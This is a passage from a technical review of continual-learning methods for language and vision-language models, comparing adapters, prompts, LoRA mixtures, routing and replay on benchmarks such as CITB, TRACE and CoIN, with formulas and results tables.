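LN rescales the numbers, $W_E$ compresses each vector of $d$ numbers to $b$, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $W_D$ expands the result back to $d$. Adding $H$ at the end means the adapter only has to learn a correction to it. Each adapter has about $2db$ weights per layer, and Madotto and colleagues tried values of $b$ from 10 to 200.

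The procedure has four steps:

1. Create a new set of adapters when a new domain arrives.
2. Train only that set on the domain's data, with the ordinary loss.
3. Freeze and store it.
4. For a new request, run the input through the model once with each stored set, and answer with the set that gives the lowest perplexity.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an input of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

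$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Suppose the hotel adapters give the three tokens of a short request probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the taxi adapters give them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The perplexities are about 2.2 and 10, so the system uses the hotel adapters, which have the lower perplexity. Because the system chooses adapters this way, it doesn't need a trained classifier that could forget earlier tasks.

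Madotto and colleagues tested AdapterCL on 37 domains in five random orders. Intent accuracy measures whether the model recognises what the user wants, and state accuracy measures whether it also gets all the details right, such as the date and destination. Slot errors are required details missing from the reply.

| Method | Intent accuracy | State accuracy | Slot errors (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
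| Sequential fine-tuning | 4.1 | 4.9 | 48.7 |
| Replay, 50 examples per domain | 81.1 | 30.3 | 17.7 |
| AdapterCL | 90.5 | 35.1 | 31.8 |
| Joint training | 95.5 | 48.9 | 12.6 |

AdapterCL picked the right adapters for 95.4% of inputs in this setting, and for 94% to 98% when the model did only one part of the job. This is impressive, since the 37 domains include near-duplicates such as restaurant services from different datasets. However, every request takes 37 passes through the model before the reply begins. The method also left out nearly twice as many required details as replay did.

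### Prompts added task by task

A module can also be a piece of input. Progressive Prompts, from Razdaibiedina and colleagues (2023), trains a short sequence of vectors $P_k$ for each task $k$ and places it before the vectors that represent the text $x$. While the model learns task $k$, it reads

$$[P_k, P_{k-1}, \dots, P_1, x],$$

and training changes only $P_k$. The language model and all earlier prompts stay fixed. For an input from task 1, the system leaves out every prompt except $P_1$, so the model computes exactly what it computed after the first stage.

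Unlike AdapterCL, this design lets a new task draw on what earlier ones learned. Earlier tasks don't benefit from later ones, because $P_1$ never changes. The design also needs the task identity of each input in order to cut the sequence of prompts at the right place. Each task adds only ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 40,960 in total, which is fewer than a rank-8 LoRA adds for a single matrix. But the prompts take up room in the input, and by the fortieth task 400 trained vectors would come before the first word.

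### A pool of LoRA modules: CoIN and MoELoRA

Choosing exactly one module is not the only option. A mixture of experts runs several modules and adds up their outputs, with weights that depend on the input. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CoIN*, applied this idea to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. With $N$ LoRA modules, a layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} \sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i(x) \, B_i A_i x, \qquad G(x) = \text{softmax}(x W_g),$$

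where $\alpha$ is a constant and $W_g$ is the router, a small trained matrix that gives each module a score. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In this method, MoELoRA, each module has rank $r/N$, so the whole pool is no larger than one ordinary LoRA apart from the router.

Their benchmark, CoIN, turns ten public datasets into eight instruction tasks. In order, these are science questions (ScienceQA), questions about text in images (TextVQA), naming objects (ImageNet), reasoning about scenes (GQA), questions from blind people (VizWiz), drawing a box around a described object (grounding), general questions (VQAv2) and more questions about text in images (OCR-VQA). The training sets range from about 12,000 to 166,000 examples, and the model makes one pass over each. The results below are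 for LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model. The two averages over tasks follow from the published scores for each task:

| Modules | Average just after each task | Average at the end | ScienceQA at the end | ImageNet at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary LoRA) | 61.4 | 28.7 | 21.3 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 61.5 | 33.4 | 47.8 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 63.5 | 36.9 | 65.4 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 63.0 | 37.1 | 63.1 | 10.5 |

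Joint training scored 57.2. Using eight modules raised the final average by 8.4 points, and ScienceQA alone accounts for more than 60% of that gain. Even with eight modules, ImageNet accuracy fell from about 97 to about 10, and grounding fell from 37.5 to 0.6.

This is not surprising, because MoELoRA never freezes anything it has trained, and every new task updates both the modules and the router. *SAME* (2026), which proposes a successor, reports that the router starts sending old inputs to unsuitable modules and that new training overwrites the modules themselves. MoELoRA is built like an architecture method but does little to isolate tasks from one another. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared it with EWC on 40% of the data, MoELoRA had the better average over the whole course of training, but its final average works out at 35.9, compared with 36.7 for EWC.

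Much of what the model forgot on CoIN was the answer format. After the last task, it answered one multiple-choice question with "New Hampshire" where the instruction asked for the letter B. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore also had a language model grade the answers on substance alone. With ordinary LoRA, the score on each task fell between the end of its training and the end of the stream by an average of 32.6 points when format counted and 10.9 when only substance did. Each task's adapter may therefore mainly need to store how to answer, which would help explain why small adapters work.

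### Scores on the same benchmark in 2026

Later methods freeze or constrain parts of the model that MoELoRA leaves free to change. Apart from *SAME*, the newest are *CART* (Zhang, Hu and Zhou, 2026), CIRA-MoE, from *On Demand, Not Uniformity* (Qin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and *CoPre-MoE* (Hu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026). The last column gives the average over the eight CoIN tasks at the end of training. MoELoRA's figure is for the original LLaVA and the others are for LLaVA-1.5, both with 7 billion parameters.

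| Method | Old modules | What sets the weights | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoELoRA | Keep training | A router that keeps training | 37.1 |
| SAME | Keep training within limits | A router with constrained updates | 66.8 |
| CIRA-MoE | Frozen | A frozen threshold for each module | 68.0 |
| CoPre-MoE | Similar ones merged, others compressed | Frozen keys | 70.0 |
| CART | Frozen, then merged beyond five | The match with each module's training inputs | 72.9 |

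CoPre-MoE's backward transfer was 0.02, so almost no forgetting remained, while SAME's was −4.2 in the same comparison.

Methods have improved since 2024, but by less than the table suggests. The original LLaVA scored 7.1 on CoIN before any training on the tasks, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 48.9, so the newer methods started from a much better model. The baselines are also unreliable. The same three researchers wrote the CART and CoPre-MoE papers, yet they list MoELoRA at 37.5 in one and 50.6 in the other. Both papers give sequential fine-tuning a final average of 29.1. On seven of the eight tasks, the scores behind that average are identical to those Chen, Zhu and colleagues published for the original LLaVA. The baseline therefore probably comes from the older model, and a large lead over it is weak evidence of progress. None of the three newest comparisons includes joint training, so it is unclear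 how much room for improvement remains.

CART stores a separate projector with each task's LoRA. The projector is a small network in LLaVA that converts image features into vectors that the language model can read, and most earlier methods kept training it on every task. To test whether freezing the LoRAs was enough, Zhang, Hu and Zhou gave each task its own LoRA, froze it after training, and told the system which LoRA to use. Accuracy on old tasks still fell substantially, because the frozen LoRAs now received image vectors unlike those they had trained on. Retraining each LoRA against the final projector recovered much of the loss. Freezing the projector from the start would avoid the problem, but the model then learned the new tasks less well. The case for separate copies also applies to any other component that feeds a frozen module.

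### Choosing the module

If the right module scores $a$ on an input, a wrong one scores $b$, and the system chooses correctly a fraction $s$ of the time, the expected score is $sa + (1-s)b$. With $a = 90$ and $b = 10$, the expected score is 86 at 95% selection accuracy and 66 at 70%. Selection errors can therefore lower scores on old tasks even when training no longer causes forgetting, and backward transfer will fall as more modules compete for the same inputs.

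A learned router is the simplest way to choose between modules, but new tasks can overwrite its weights. The main version of *CoRe-MoE* (2026) had a final average of 71.2 and a backward transfer of −0.02. With one global router, the average fell to 54.6 and backward transfer to −19.3. Both versions used the same kind of module, so the router seems to have caused most of the decline.

Keys avoid this problem. Each module has a trained vector, its key, and the system compares the keys with a query vector that a frozen part of the model computes from the input. In CoPre-MoE, module $i$ also has a vector $a_i$ that picks out the relevant features of the query $q$, and its score is the cosine similarity

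$$c_i = \cos(q \odot a_i, k_i),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The old keys never change, and an extra loss pushes new keys towards right angles with them. A softmax then turns the scores into weights, so the closest keys count most. Liao, He and colleagues (2025), in *DATA*, use almost the same formula with language models to decide how strongly two LoRA modules should act.

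CART needs no trained keys. After each task it stores the average feature vector $\mu_i$ of the training inputs, and it keeps one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary within tasks. A new input with features $h$ gives module $i$ a relevance proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h - \mu_i)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_i)\right).$$

If the quadratic expression is 1 for one module and 4 for another, their weights are 0.82 and 0.18. CART computes weights this way for the projectors and for the LoRA modules, then adjusts the two sets so that a projector and a LoRA from the same task tend to be used together. On UCIT, a six-task benchmark that overlaps less with LLaVA's original training data, the full method scored 75.7, compared with 68.3 when using only the best match for each part and 69.9 when mixing without the adjustment. Mixing probably helps because a wrong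 match then affects only part of the output.

The instruction is another possible signal. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *StrLoRA* that instruction text fell into distinct clusters by task, while image features overlapped. Using the instruction should suit text-only streams, where each task often has its own definition. It is less promising where tasks share a template. In CoIN's standard version, six of the eight tasks end with the same sentence asking for a single word or phrase, so only the question and the image can distinguish them.

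Of these methods, only AdapterCL has a measured selection accuracy. The others have only final task scores, which depend both on how good the modules are and on how well the system chooses among them. Telling the system the correct task, as in the projector experiment, would separate the two effects.

### When modules do not help one another

Isolating tasks prevents interference but also blocks useful transfer. Madotto and colleagues call the lost transfer AdapterCL's main disadvantage, and it plausibly explains why AdapterCL's replies lacked details. Some domains had only a few hundred examples, and their adapters could learn nothing from similar domains. Replay also overtook AdapterCL when given more examples. When the model only had to track the details of a dialogue, AdapterCL scored 37.9, while replay scored 39.4 with 50 examples per domain, 43.1 with 100 and 48.2 with 500. Joint training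 scored 50.0.

Separate modules also learn the same things repeatedly. Hu, Zhang and Zhou trained modules for the six UCIT tasks, then replaced those most similar to another task's modules with that task's versions. The score for captioning photographs barely changed (57.39 before and 57.41 after). Recognising objects in artistic images suffered more but kept about 90% of its score. Much of the linear growth is therefore duplication, though some modules hold task-specific information.

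One response is to add modules only where the old ones fall short. Before training on a new task, CIRA-MoE runs 1% of the data through the model. Each old module accepts a token if the token's similarity to the module's stored vector passes the module's own threshold. Layers where many tokens are rejected by every old module receive up to two new ones. The average number of new modules per position fell from 1.54 for the second task to 0.86 for the sixth. Choosing the layers this way scored 63.3 on UCIT, compared with 61.9 for spreading the same number of modules evenly, so placement matters only a little. Weakening new modules on tokens that old ones already handle well added 5.4 points.

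CoPre-MoE shares parameters more aggressively. It trains four rank-4 modules for each task. After the first task, it keeps a common pool of four modules, and at each later boundary it does the following:

1. Estimate, from statistics saved during training, how much the outputs would change if it merged each new module with one in the common pool.
2. Merge the two new modules that fit best, giving more weight to each module on the input features it used most.
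3. Store the other two as $U C_j V$, where $U$ and $V$ are common to all such modules and only the 16 by 16 matrix $C_j$ belongs to one of them.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 module has 32,768 parameters and a $C_j$ has 256. Forty tasks would add about 31% to the matrix without sharing and about 1.7% with it, not counting the keys. On the six UCIT tasks, Hu, Zhang and Zhou measured 78 million added parameters, 68% fewer than MoELoRA's 247 million.

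However, $U$ and $V$ can represent only 16 directions, however many tasks there are, and the method recomputes them at every task boundary from modules it has already approximated. Errors could therefore build up, much as constraints do in regularisation, but six or eight tasks are too few to show this. CART's experiments suggest that such limits matter. CART caps the pool at five modules and, when a sixth arrives, averages the two whose training inputs were most alike. On the six UCIT tasks, lowering the cap from five to four reduced the final average from 75.7 to 70.9. Merging two modules at random instead lowered it by another 6.2 points.

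Keeping only part of the system separate gives weaker protection against forgetting. Liao and colleagues' method freezes the parts that set the weights for old tasks, but its two LoRA modules keep training. On the eight-task TRACE stream with Llama 2, its average forgetting was 8.6 points, compared with 13.8 for a single LoRA trained in sequence.

### Isolating first and combining afterwards

Merging everything at the end removes the selection problem altogether. Zeng, Li and Ayesh (2025), in *Neural Networks Remember More*, train one module $\Phi_i$ for each task, subtract the starting weights $\Phi_{\text{pre}}$, and add up the differences:

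$$\tau = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda \left(\Phi_i - \Phi_{\text{pre}}\right).$$

They then run the language model with the single combined module on every input. They chose the scale $\lambda = 0.25$ using validation data. This technique, known as task arithmetic, needs no router or task label at test time, and the final model does not grow with the number of tasks.

The experiments used RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on five datasets for classifying text by topic or sentiment. Combined adapters averaged 77.2 and combined LoRA modules averaged 75.8. EPI, which keeps a separate prefix for each task and predicts the task at test time, scored 76.3. On smaller samples of the same data, the combined adapters scored 74.2, close to joint training at 75.6 and well above replay at 60.3.

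The result depends almost entirely on where each module starts. When every module began from fresh weights, the combination scored 30.0 with adapters and 22.0 with LoRA. Starting each one from the previous task's module raised the scores to 77.2 and 75.5. Zeng and colleagues describe this as knowledge transfer, but it also makes the modules less independent. If all the differences are relative to the same original weights, as the formula implies, adding five of them at a scale of 0.25 gives 1.25 times their average. The combined module is then close to an average of five snapshots from one sequential training run. This may limit forgetting well, but it doesn't show that independently trained modules can be added together. The tasks were also easy to reconcile because every answer was a label. It is still unclear whether the method works for instruction tasks with long answers.

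## Comparisons of the three families on the same instruction tasks

Researchers who propose a method usually choose their own model, tasks and rival methods, so scores from different papers are a poor guide to how the three families compare. A better comparison uses the same model and task sequence for at least one method from each family. Zhang and colleagues did this first for instruction tuning, with their benchmark CITB. Later comparisons use larger models and harder tasks, and their rankings differ from CITB's.

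### CITB's design and its 19-task stream

The CITB experiments start from T5-small, which has only about 60 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues first tuned it on 100 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with 100 examples each, so that it could follow some instructions. They then trained it on a stream of 19 dialogue tasks with 500 examples each. Eleven involve writing dialogue, four identifying intentions, and four tracking the state of a conversation.

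The scores are mean ROUGE-L over three random seeds, measured after the stream on the 19 stream tasks, the 100 initial tasks and 119 tasks the model never trained on. The L2 penalty and EWC represent regularisation, and AdapterCL represents architecture. Replay and A-GEM keep 10 or 50 examples of every earlier task, including the 100 initial ones. The column for scores just after each task is calculated from the final average and backward transfer.

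| Method | Just after each task | End of stream | Initial tasks | Unseen tasks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model before the stream | | 22.5 | 43.5 | 36.5 | |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 40.1 | 35.7 | 38.6 | 32.3 | 0.6 |
| L2 penalty | 39.2 | 35.6 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 0.6 |
| EWC | 40.9 | 34.5 | 37.0 | 32.5 | 1.1 |
| A-GEM, 50 examples | 40.6 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 32.6 | 1.3 |
| Replay, 10 examples | 39.6 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 32.4 | 1.4 |
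| Replay, 50 examples | 38.9 | 40.4 | 47.1 | 31.8 | 3.2 |
| Joint training | | 42.1 | 44.7 | 32.8 | 1.1 |
| Sequential, from an untuned T5 | 39.8 | 29.6 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| AdapterCL, from an untuned T5 | 28.8 | 8.1 | | | 0.4 |

Only replay beat sequential fine-tuning, and with 50 examples per task it came within two points of joint training. Its advantage was in retention, since every model that started from the tuned T5 learned the new tasks about equally well, scoring between 38.9 and 40.9 just after training on each one.

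This form of replay takes a lot of compute, however. At the last stage the buffer holds 50 examples from each of 118 earlier tasks, so the model trains on 5,900 old examples and 500 new ones. One pass at every stage covers about 113,000 examples in total, compared with 19,500 for one pass of joint training. Joint training took a third of the time. The buffer also held half of the initial tuning data, so retraining would have been more sensible. Replay with 10 examples per task represents the method more fairly, and it still beat the penalties by about three points.

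AdapterCL's score of 8.1 is weak evidence about adapters. Zhang and colleagues started it from a T5 with no instruction tuning, because training an adapter for each of the 100 initial tasks would have taken too much compute. They suggest that the lack of instruction tuning and the small number of trainable weights kept the model from learning complex instructions. That seems to explain only part of the low score. AdapterCL averaged 28.8 just after each task and then lost about 21 points, although later training cannot change a frozen adapter. The loss must therefore come from using the wrong adapter at test time, which is plausible because the 19 dialogue tasks resemble one another.

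### The 38-task stream

The longer stream adds 19 tasks of 15 other types, such as sorting letters, changing the style of a review and detecting toxic language. To save compute, Zhang and colleagues used 100 training examples per task and kept 10.

| Method | Just after each task | End of stream | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 37.5 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| L2 penalty | 40.0 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
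| EWC | 42.5 | 38.6 | 34.0 |
| A-GEM | 43.0 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| Replay | 46.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 |
| Joint training | | 44.9 | 33.9 |

Replay leads again, but here its lead comes from learning new tasks better rather than from retaining old ones. Its scores just after each task were nine points higher than those of sequential fine-tuning, while its backward transfer was slightly worse (−3.6 against −2.8). Replay's extra training probably explains some of this. With 100 examples in batches of 16, sequential fine-tuning makes 7 updates per pass over the data, for at most 15 passes. At the last stage, replay adds 1,370 old examples and makes 92 updates per pass. The smaller leads of EWC and A-GEM are harder to explain, since both methods only restrict the updates that sequential fine-tuning would make.

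The order is almost reversed on the unseen tasks. The model scored 36.5 on them before training on the stream. Afterwards it scored 35.9 with sequential fine-tuning and 30.1 with replay, the lowest of any method that started from the tuned model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer and more varied streams cause less forgetting, since backward transfer under sequential fine-tuning was −4.6 on 19 tasks and −2.8 on 38. But the shorter stream also had more training examples per task (500, compared with 100 in the longer one). In a separate experiment on the dialogue stream, they varied this number from 10 to 500 and found that both forward and backward transfer tended to fall at the larger sizes. The model may therefore have forgotten more on the shorter stream because it trained on more examples per task.

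### How much the wording of the instruction matters

Why did sequential fine-tuning do so well? Zhang and colleagues suspected the written instructions, and tested this with the prompt experiment mentioned earlier, on the 38-task stream. Its full results also cover a prompt with only a definition, and the unseen tasks:

| Prompt | Just after each task | End of stream | Backward transfer | Unseen tasks |
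|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task label only | 43.4 | 13.9 | −30.3 | 2.8 |
| Definition | 44.7 | 38.0 | −6.9 | 23.6 |
| Definition, two positive examples | 37.5 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 35.9 |
| Definition, two positive and two negative examples | 47.3 | 40.4 | −7.1 | 35.7 |

The model learned the tasks almost equally well from labels and definitions, but it then lost more than four times as much performance with labels. With only a label, the weights have to store what the label stands for, and later training can overwrite that. A definition supplies the information again in every prompt. The effect does not depend on the initial instruction tuning, because a T5 without it had a backward transfer of −27.7 with labels and −7.3 with definitions.

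The two positive examples brought backward transfer closer to zero, but the model had also learned less to begin with, and its final average was lower than with a definition alone. The examples did help on unseen tasks, where the score rose from 23.6 to 35.9. The score of 2.8 with labels is weak evidence of forgetting, since a label gives the model little information about a task it has never trained on.

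CITB's most useful finding for anyone preparing a stream is that a written definition reduced forgetting by more than 23 points. By comparison, the best and worst methods on the same stream differed by about 8 points in final average, excluding the two that began from an untuned model.

### Unseen tasks in CITB and Continual-T0

The CITB results on unseen tasks conflict with those of Scialom and colleagues. Their Continual-T0 models, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, lost less than two points on unseen tasks with 1% replay, but the 3-billion-parameter model's scores collapsed without replay. On CITB's longer stream, the score fell by six points with replay and barely fell without it.

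Model size is an obvious possible explanation, as T5-small is at least fifty times smaller. Scialom and colleagues ran their stream on T5-small but did not measure its performance on unseen tasks, so their results cannot show whether size is the cause.

Buffer sizes also differ. Continual-T0 replayed 1,000 examples per dataset, while the CITB stream of 38 tasks replayed 10. Those 10 are replayed at every stage for up to 15 passes, so the model may see an example from an initial task as many as 570 times. Memorising a few answers could easily damage general ability, but on the 19-task stream, raising the buffer from 10 to 50 examples did not help (32.4 and 31.8, within the spread between seeds). Joint training also ended below the tuned model on unseen tasks in both streams, so training on this mixture of tasks seems to reduce general ability somewhat even when the tasks are not learned in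 sequence.

The choice of metric is a weaker explanation, because Scialom and colleagues found smaller losses even though they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Exact match is stricter than ROUGE-L and should make losses look larger.

The studies probably disagree about replay mainly because they differ in the amount of new training. Continual-T0 trained on 100,000 examples of each new task, whereas CITB used 100 or 500. Heavy training on a new task causes a lot of forgetting, which replay can prevent. Light training causes little forgetting, so the side effects of repeating a tiny buffer many times can outweigh the protection. This would also explain why the studies disagree about what happens without replay, though nobody has varied the amounts of new training and replay together.

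### Task order

Scialom and colleagues describe replay as unaffected by task order, based on one run of the smaller model with the eight tasks reversed. Most scores moved by less than two points, and the largest change was about five points, on a measure of text simplification. Zhang and colleagues conclude the opposite from three random orders of the 19 dialogue tasks. Their plots show the average score over the tasks learned so far fluctuating sharply.

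Part of that fluctuation is unrelated to learning, because the average over the tasks so far changes whenever an easy or hard task is added, even if the model forgets nothing. Testing the effect of task order requires the final scores on a fixed set of tasks.

In *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum*, Tang, Yuen and colleagues (2026) split the eight tasks of TRACE, a benchmark described below, into two groups of four. They trained one LoRA adapter of rank 64 on each group, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and changed only the order of tasks within each group. One group's final score was between 54.0 and 55.8 in all three orders. The other group's was 25.9 and 27.8 in two random orders and 33.9 in an order chosen to keep neighbouring tasks compatible. Order can therefore change the final score by eight points or hardly at all, depending on the tasks.

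Order also mattered more than the number of adapters. Two adapters with random groups and random orders averaged 36.9, while one shared adapter of the same total rank, trained in a hand-picked order, averaged 42.1. Tang and colleagues' automatic grouping and ordering reached 44.8, but it compares all the tasks before training begins, so a developer whose tasks arrive over time cannot use it. Most comparisons test few orders. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) uses two of the 40,320 possible orders for TRACE.

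### TRACE

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, objected that older streams consist mostly of simple tasks, some of which the models have already met during instruction tuning. They chose eight newer and harder datasets, sampled 5,000 training examples from each, and trained models in this order:

| Task | What the model does |
|---|---|
| C-STANCE | Identifies the stance of Chinese social-media posts |
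| FOMC | Classifies central-bank statements as hawkish or dovish |
| MeetingBank | Summarises city council meetings |
| Py150 | Completes a line of Python code |
| ScienceQA | Answers school science questions |
| NumGLUE-cm and NumGLUE-ds | Solve arithmetic problems (two tasks) |
| 20Minuten | Simplifies German-language news |

According to *SAE-FD* (2026), the official scoring requires an exact match for the two classification tasks and both arithmetic tasks, checks the first character for ScienceQA, and uses text similarity for code. An average over the eight tasks therefore combines different scales, and a model that changes only its answer format can lose most of its score on the four exact-match tasks.

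Wang and colleagues tested five chat models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. Replay mixed in 10% of the old tasks' data plus examples from LIMA, a small set of general instructions. As a reference, they also put six worked examples of each task into the prompt, with no training. The final averages were:

| Model | Examples in prompt | Sequential, all weights | Sequential, one LoRA | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
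| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 38.9 | 48.7 | 12.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 41.9 | 49.9 | 28.0 | 56.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 42.2 | 49.2 | 33.4 | 55.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.9 | 51.7 | 31.6 | 56.9 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 44.6 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 51.7 |

Replay scored highest on every model, 5 to 8 points above sequential fine-tuning, and its backward transfer was always slightly positive. This agrees with CITB, although the models here are more than a hundred times larger. Training a single LoRA on the tasks in sequence usually caused severe forgetting, with backward transfer as low as −45.7.

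The picture changes for abilities outside the stream. These are the scores of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on four general tests:

| Test | Before | Sequential, all weights | Sequential, one LoRA | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 54.6 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.1 | 2.1 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 49.7 | 19.5 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
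| Questions in several languages (TyDiQA) | 27.7 | 32.3 | 26.9 | 32.5 |

The single LoRA preserved mathematical ability best on all five models, although it forgot the most on the stream tasks on every model except Baichuan 2. Replay did not preserve mathematical ability on any of them. This result is closer to CITB's than to Continual-T0's, and suggests that a larger model is not enough to protect abilities that the replay buffer does not cover.

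Wang and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the form of the training answers. The answers in the arithmetic tasks are bare numbers, so the model practises answering without writing out its working. Its reasoning score rose after ScienceQA, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. They then had GPT-4 write step-by-step reasoning for every training answer. With 500 examples per task, this raised the final average of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 23.0 to 46.6, and its GSM8K score was 12.7 points higher than with ordinary sequential fine-tuning. Like CITB's definitions, the added text changes the data rather than the training method.

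TRACE compares the three families less evenly than it appears to. Its tables include no results for an EWC-type penalty, and it ran its two architecture methods on 500 examples per task but replay on 5,000. At 500 examples, Progressive Prompts scored 46.2 and O-LoRA 41.3, compared with 52.3 for joint training. Both architecture methods clearly beat sequential fine-tuning, which scored 23.0, but the tables can't be used to rank them against replay.

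The comparison by Nayak and colleagues described earlier understates how much better their method, OSFT, retains earlier tasks than sequential fine-tuning does. For sequential fine-tuning, their table pairs a final average of 23.0 with a backward transfer of −8.3, but these numbers come from different runs in TRACE. The −8.3 is from the run with 5,000 examples, while the run with 500 examples ended at 23.0 and lost 19 points. OSFT's advantage in retention is therefore about 12 points rather than 1.

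### Vision-language models from two starting points

All the CITB methods began from a model that already followed instructions, except AdapterCL, joint training and one baseline. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested how much this starting point matters. They started one stream of tasks from BLIP2, which had only learned to connect images with text, and another from InstructBLIP, which had also been instruction-tuned on many tasks. Training changed only parts of the module that connects the image encoder to the frozen language model. The replay method stored 1% of each dataset. The architecture method, EProj, gives each task its own projection layer and uses the similarity of images and instructions to pick one at test time.

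| Method | From BLIP2: final average | Forgetting | From InstructBLIP: final average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 45.6 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 21.1 |
| EWC | 58.8 | 25.8 | 70.0 | 8.2 |
| A-GEM | 77.6 | 9.0 | 68.3 | 11.3 |
| Replay | 80.9 | 4.8 | 72.0 | 7.0 |
| EProj | 80.7 | 1.7 | 73.0 | 2.7 |

Forgetting is again the average drop from a task's best earlier score. The two streams contain different tasks, so scores can be reliably compared only within a stream. EWC trailed replay by 22 points when training started from BLIP2 and by 2 points when it started from InstructBLIP, where EWC also overtook A-GEM. Of the three families, regularisation depends most on the starting model.

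Instruction tuning reduced forgetting even under plain sequential fine-tuning. When He and colleagues trained models on the second stream's four new tasks, forgetting was 41.9 points starting from BLIP2 and 23.9 starting from the instruction-tuned InstructBLIP. They suggest that a model without instruction tuning merely fits one dataset at a time. For example, after training on short answers to questions about images, it also gave shorter captions.

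They also found that similar tasks interfere less, so their version of EWC loosens the constraint on weights that mattered mainly to old tasks resembling the new one. Starting from InstructBLIP, this cut forgetting from 8.2 to 5.8, but starting from BLIP2, it raised the final average by only 0.2. Similarity also made EProj tolerant of choosing the wrong layer, presumably because the layers for similar tasks do nearly the same job. On one set of image questions, it chose the right layer only 58% of the time but scored 66.0, against 70.1 when the right layer was always used.

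Preserving captioning raises the average more than preserving question answering does, because caption scores can exceed 100 (EProj finished at 126.7 on one captioning task), while scores on the question tasks lie mostly between 50 and 70. The language model and the image encoder both stayed frozen, so the results concern forgetting in a small connecting module.

### All three families on newer models

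*From Weights to Features* (2026) tests all three families on TRACE with Gemma 2 9B, and most of the same methods with Llama 3.1 8B. A third experiment trains Gemma 2 on MedCL, a stream of ten biomedical tasks. Both models date from 2024, which makes them newer than the models originally tested on TRACE but two years older than the paper.

The paper also proposes a penalty of its own. Its argument is that a single weight serves many unrelated concepts, so protecting it for one task also restricts others. The method therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, few of them active at once, each of which tends to respond to one concept. With $F$ features, it adds the penalty

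$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i \max(0, d_i - \varepsilon)^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the average change in feature $i$ during training, $\varepsilon$ is a change small enough to ignore, and $p_i$ says how strongly to protect the feature. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a feature that changes by 0.1 adds nothing to the sum, and a fully protected one that changes by 0.5 adds 0.09. A second term requires the features that the current task uses to change by some minimum, so that the model cannot satisfy the penalty by learning nothing.

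One version stores no old data and protects the features that the current task does not use. The other stores 200 sequences per old task and penalises changes on those. The final averages over three seeds, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Method | Gemma 2, TRACE | Llama 3.1, TRACE | Gemma 2, MedCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 37.9 | 55.6 | 48.2 |
| EWC | 52.4 | 56.4 | 47.7 |
| Feature penalty, no stored data | 53.9 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
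| Replay, 2% of old examples | 53.4 | | |
| Replay, 10% of old examples | 54.2 | | |
| Feature penalty on stored sequences | 55.9 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| O-LoRA | 62.7 | 60.2 | 50.9 |

CITB found that regularisation penalties do no better than sequential fine-tuning, and this holds in two of the three columns. EWC scores within a point of sequential fine-tuning with Llama 3.1 on TRACE and with Gemma 2 on MedCL. With Gemma 2 on TRACE, EWC scores 14.5 points higher, mostly because Gemma forgets much more than Llama there under sequential fine-tuning (−18.5 against −5.1). How much a method appears to help therefore depends heavily on how much the model forgets without it.

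Replay's clear lead over penalties did not recur on TRACE with Gemma 2. Replaying 10% of the old examples scored less than two points above EWC, a gap about the size of the variation between seeds, and increasing the buffer from 2% to 10% gained less than a point. Replay's backward transfer was −3.6, whereas it was positive in the original TRACE runs. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* also reports negative values for plain replay on the same benchmark, −4.3 and −3.4. In contrast, *SuRe* (2025), which proposes replaying the examples that most surprise the model, reports that replay consistently beat both EWC and O-LoRA on two benchmarks, and concludes that the literature underrates replay.

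The poor result for architecture methods no longer holds. O-LoRA has the highest score on TRACE with Gemma 2 and ties for the highest with Llama 3.1. With Gemma 2 it leads because it learned the tasks better, averaging 64.8 just after each task while the other methods averaged 56 to 59. Some of that lead may come from the adapter settings, since O-LoRA used those from its own paper and the others shared a different configuration. Isolating tasks seems to have hurt O-LoRA on MedCL, where it learned them less well than sequential fine-tuning did (57.6 against 66.7).

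O-LoRA's results elsewhere are just as unstable. When Tang and colleagues gave each task an adapter of rank 16, to match the total rank of their own method, O-LoRA scored 30.8, below even their randomly grouped adapters. A ranking that represents each family by one method in one configuration, as CITB's does, is therefore fragile.

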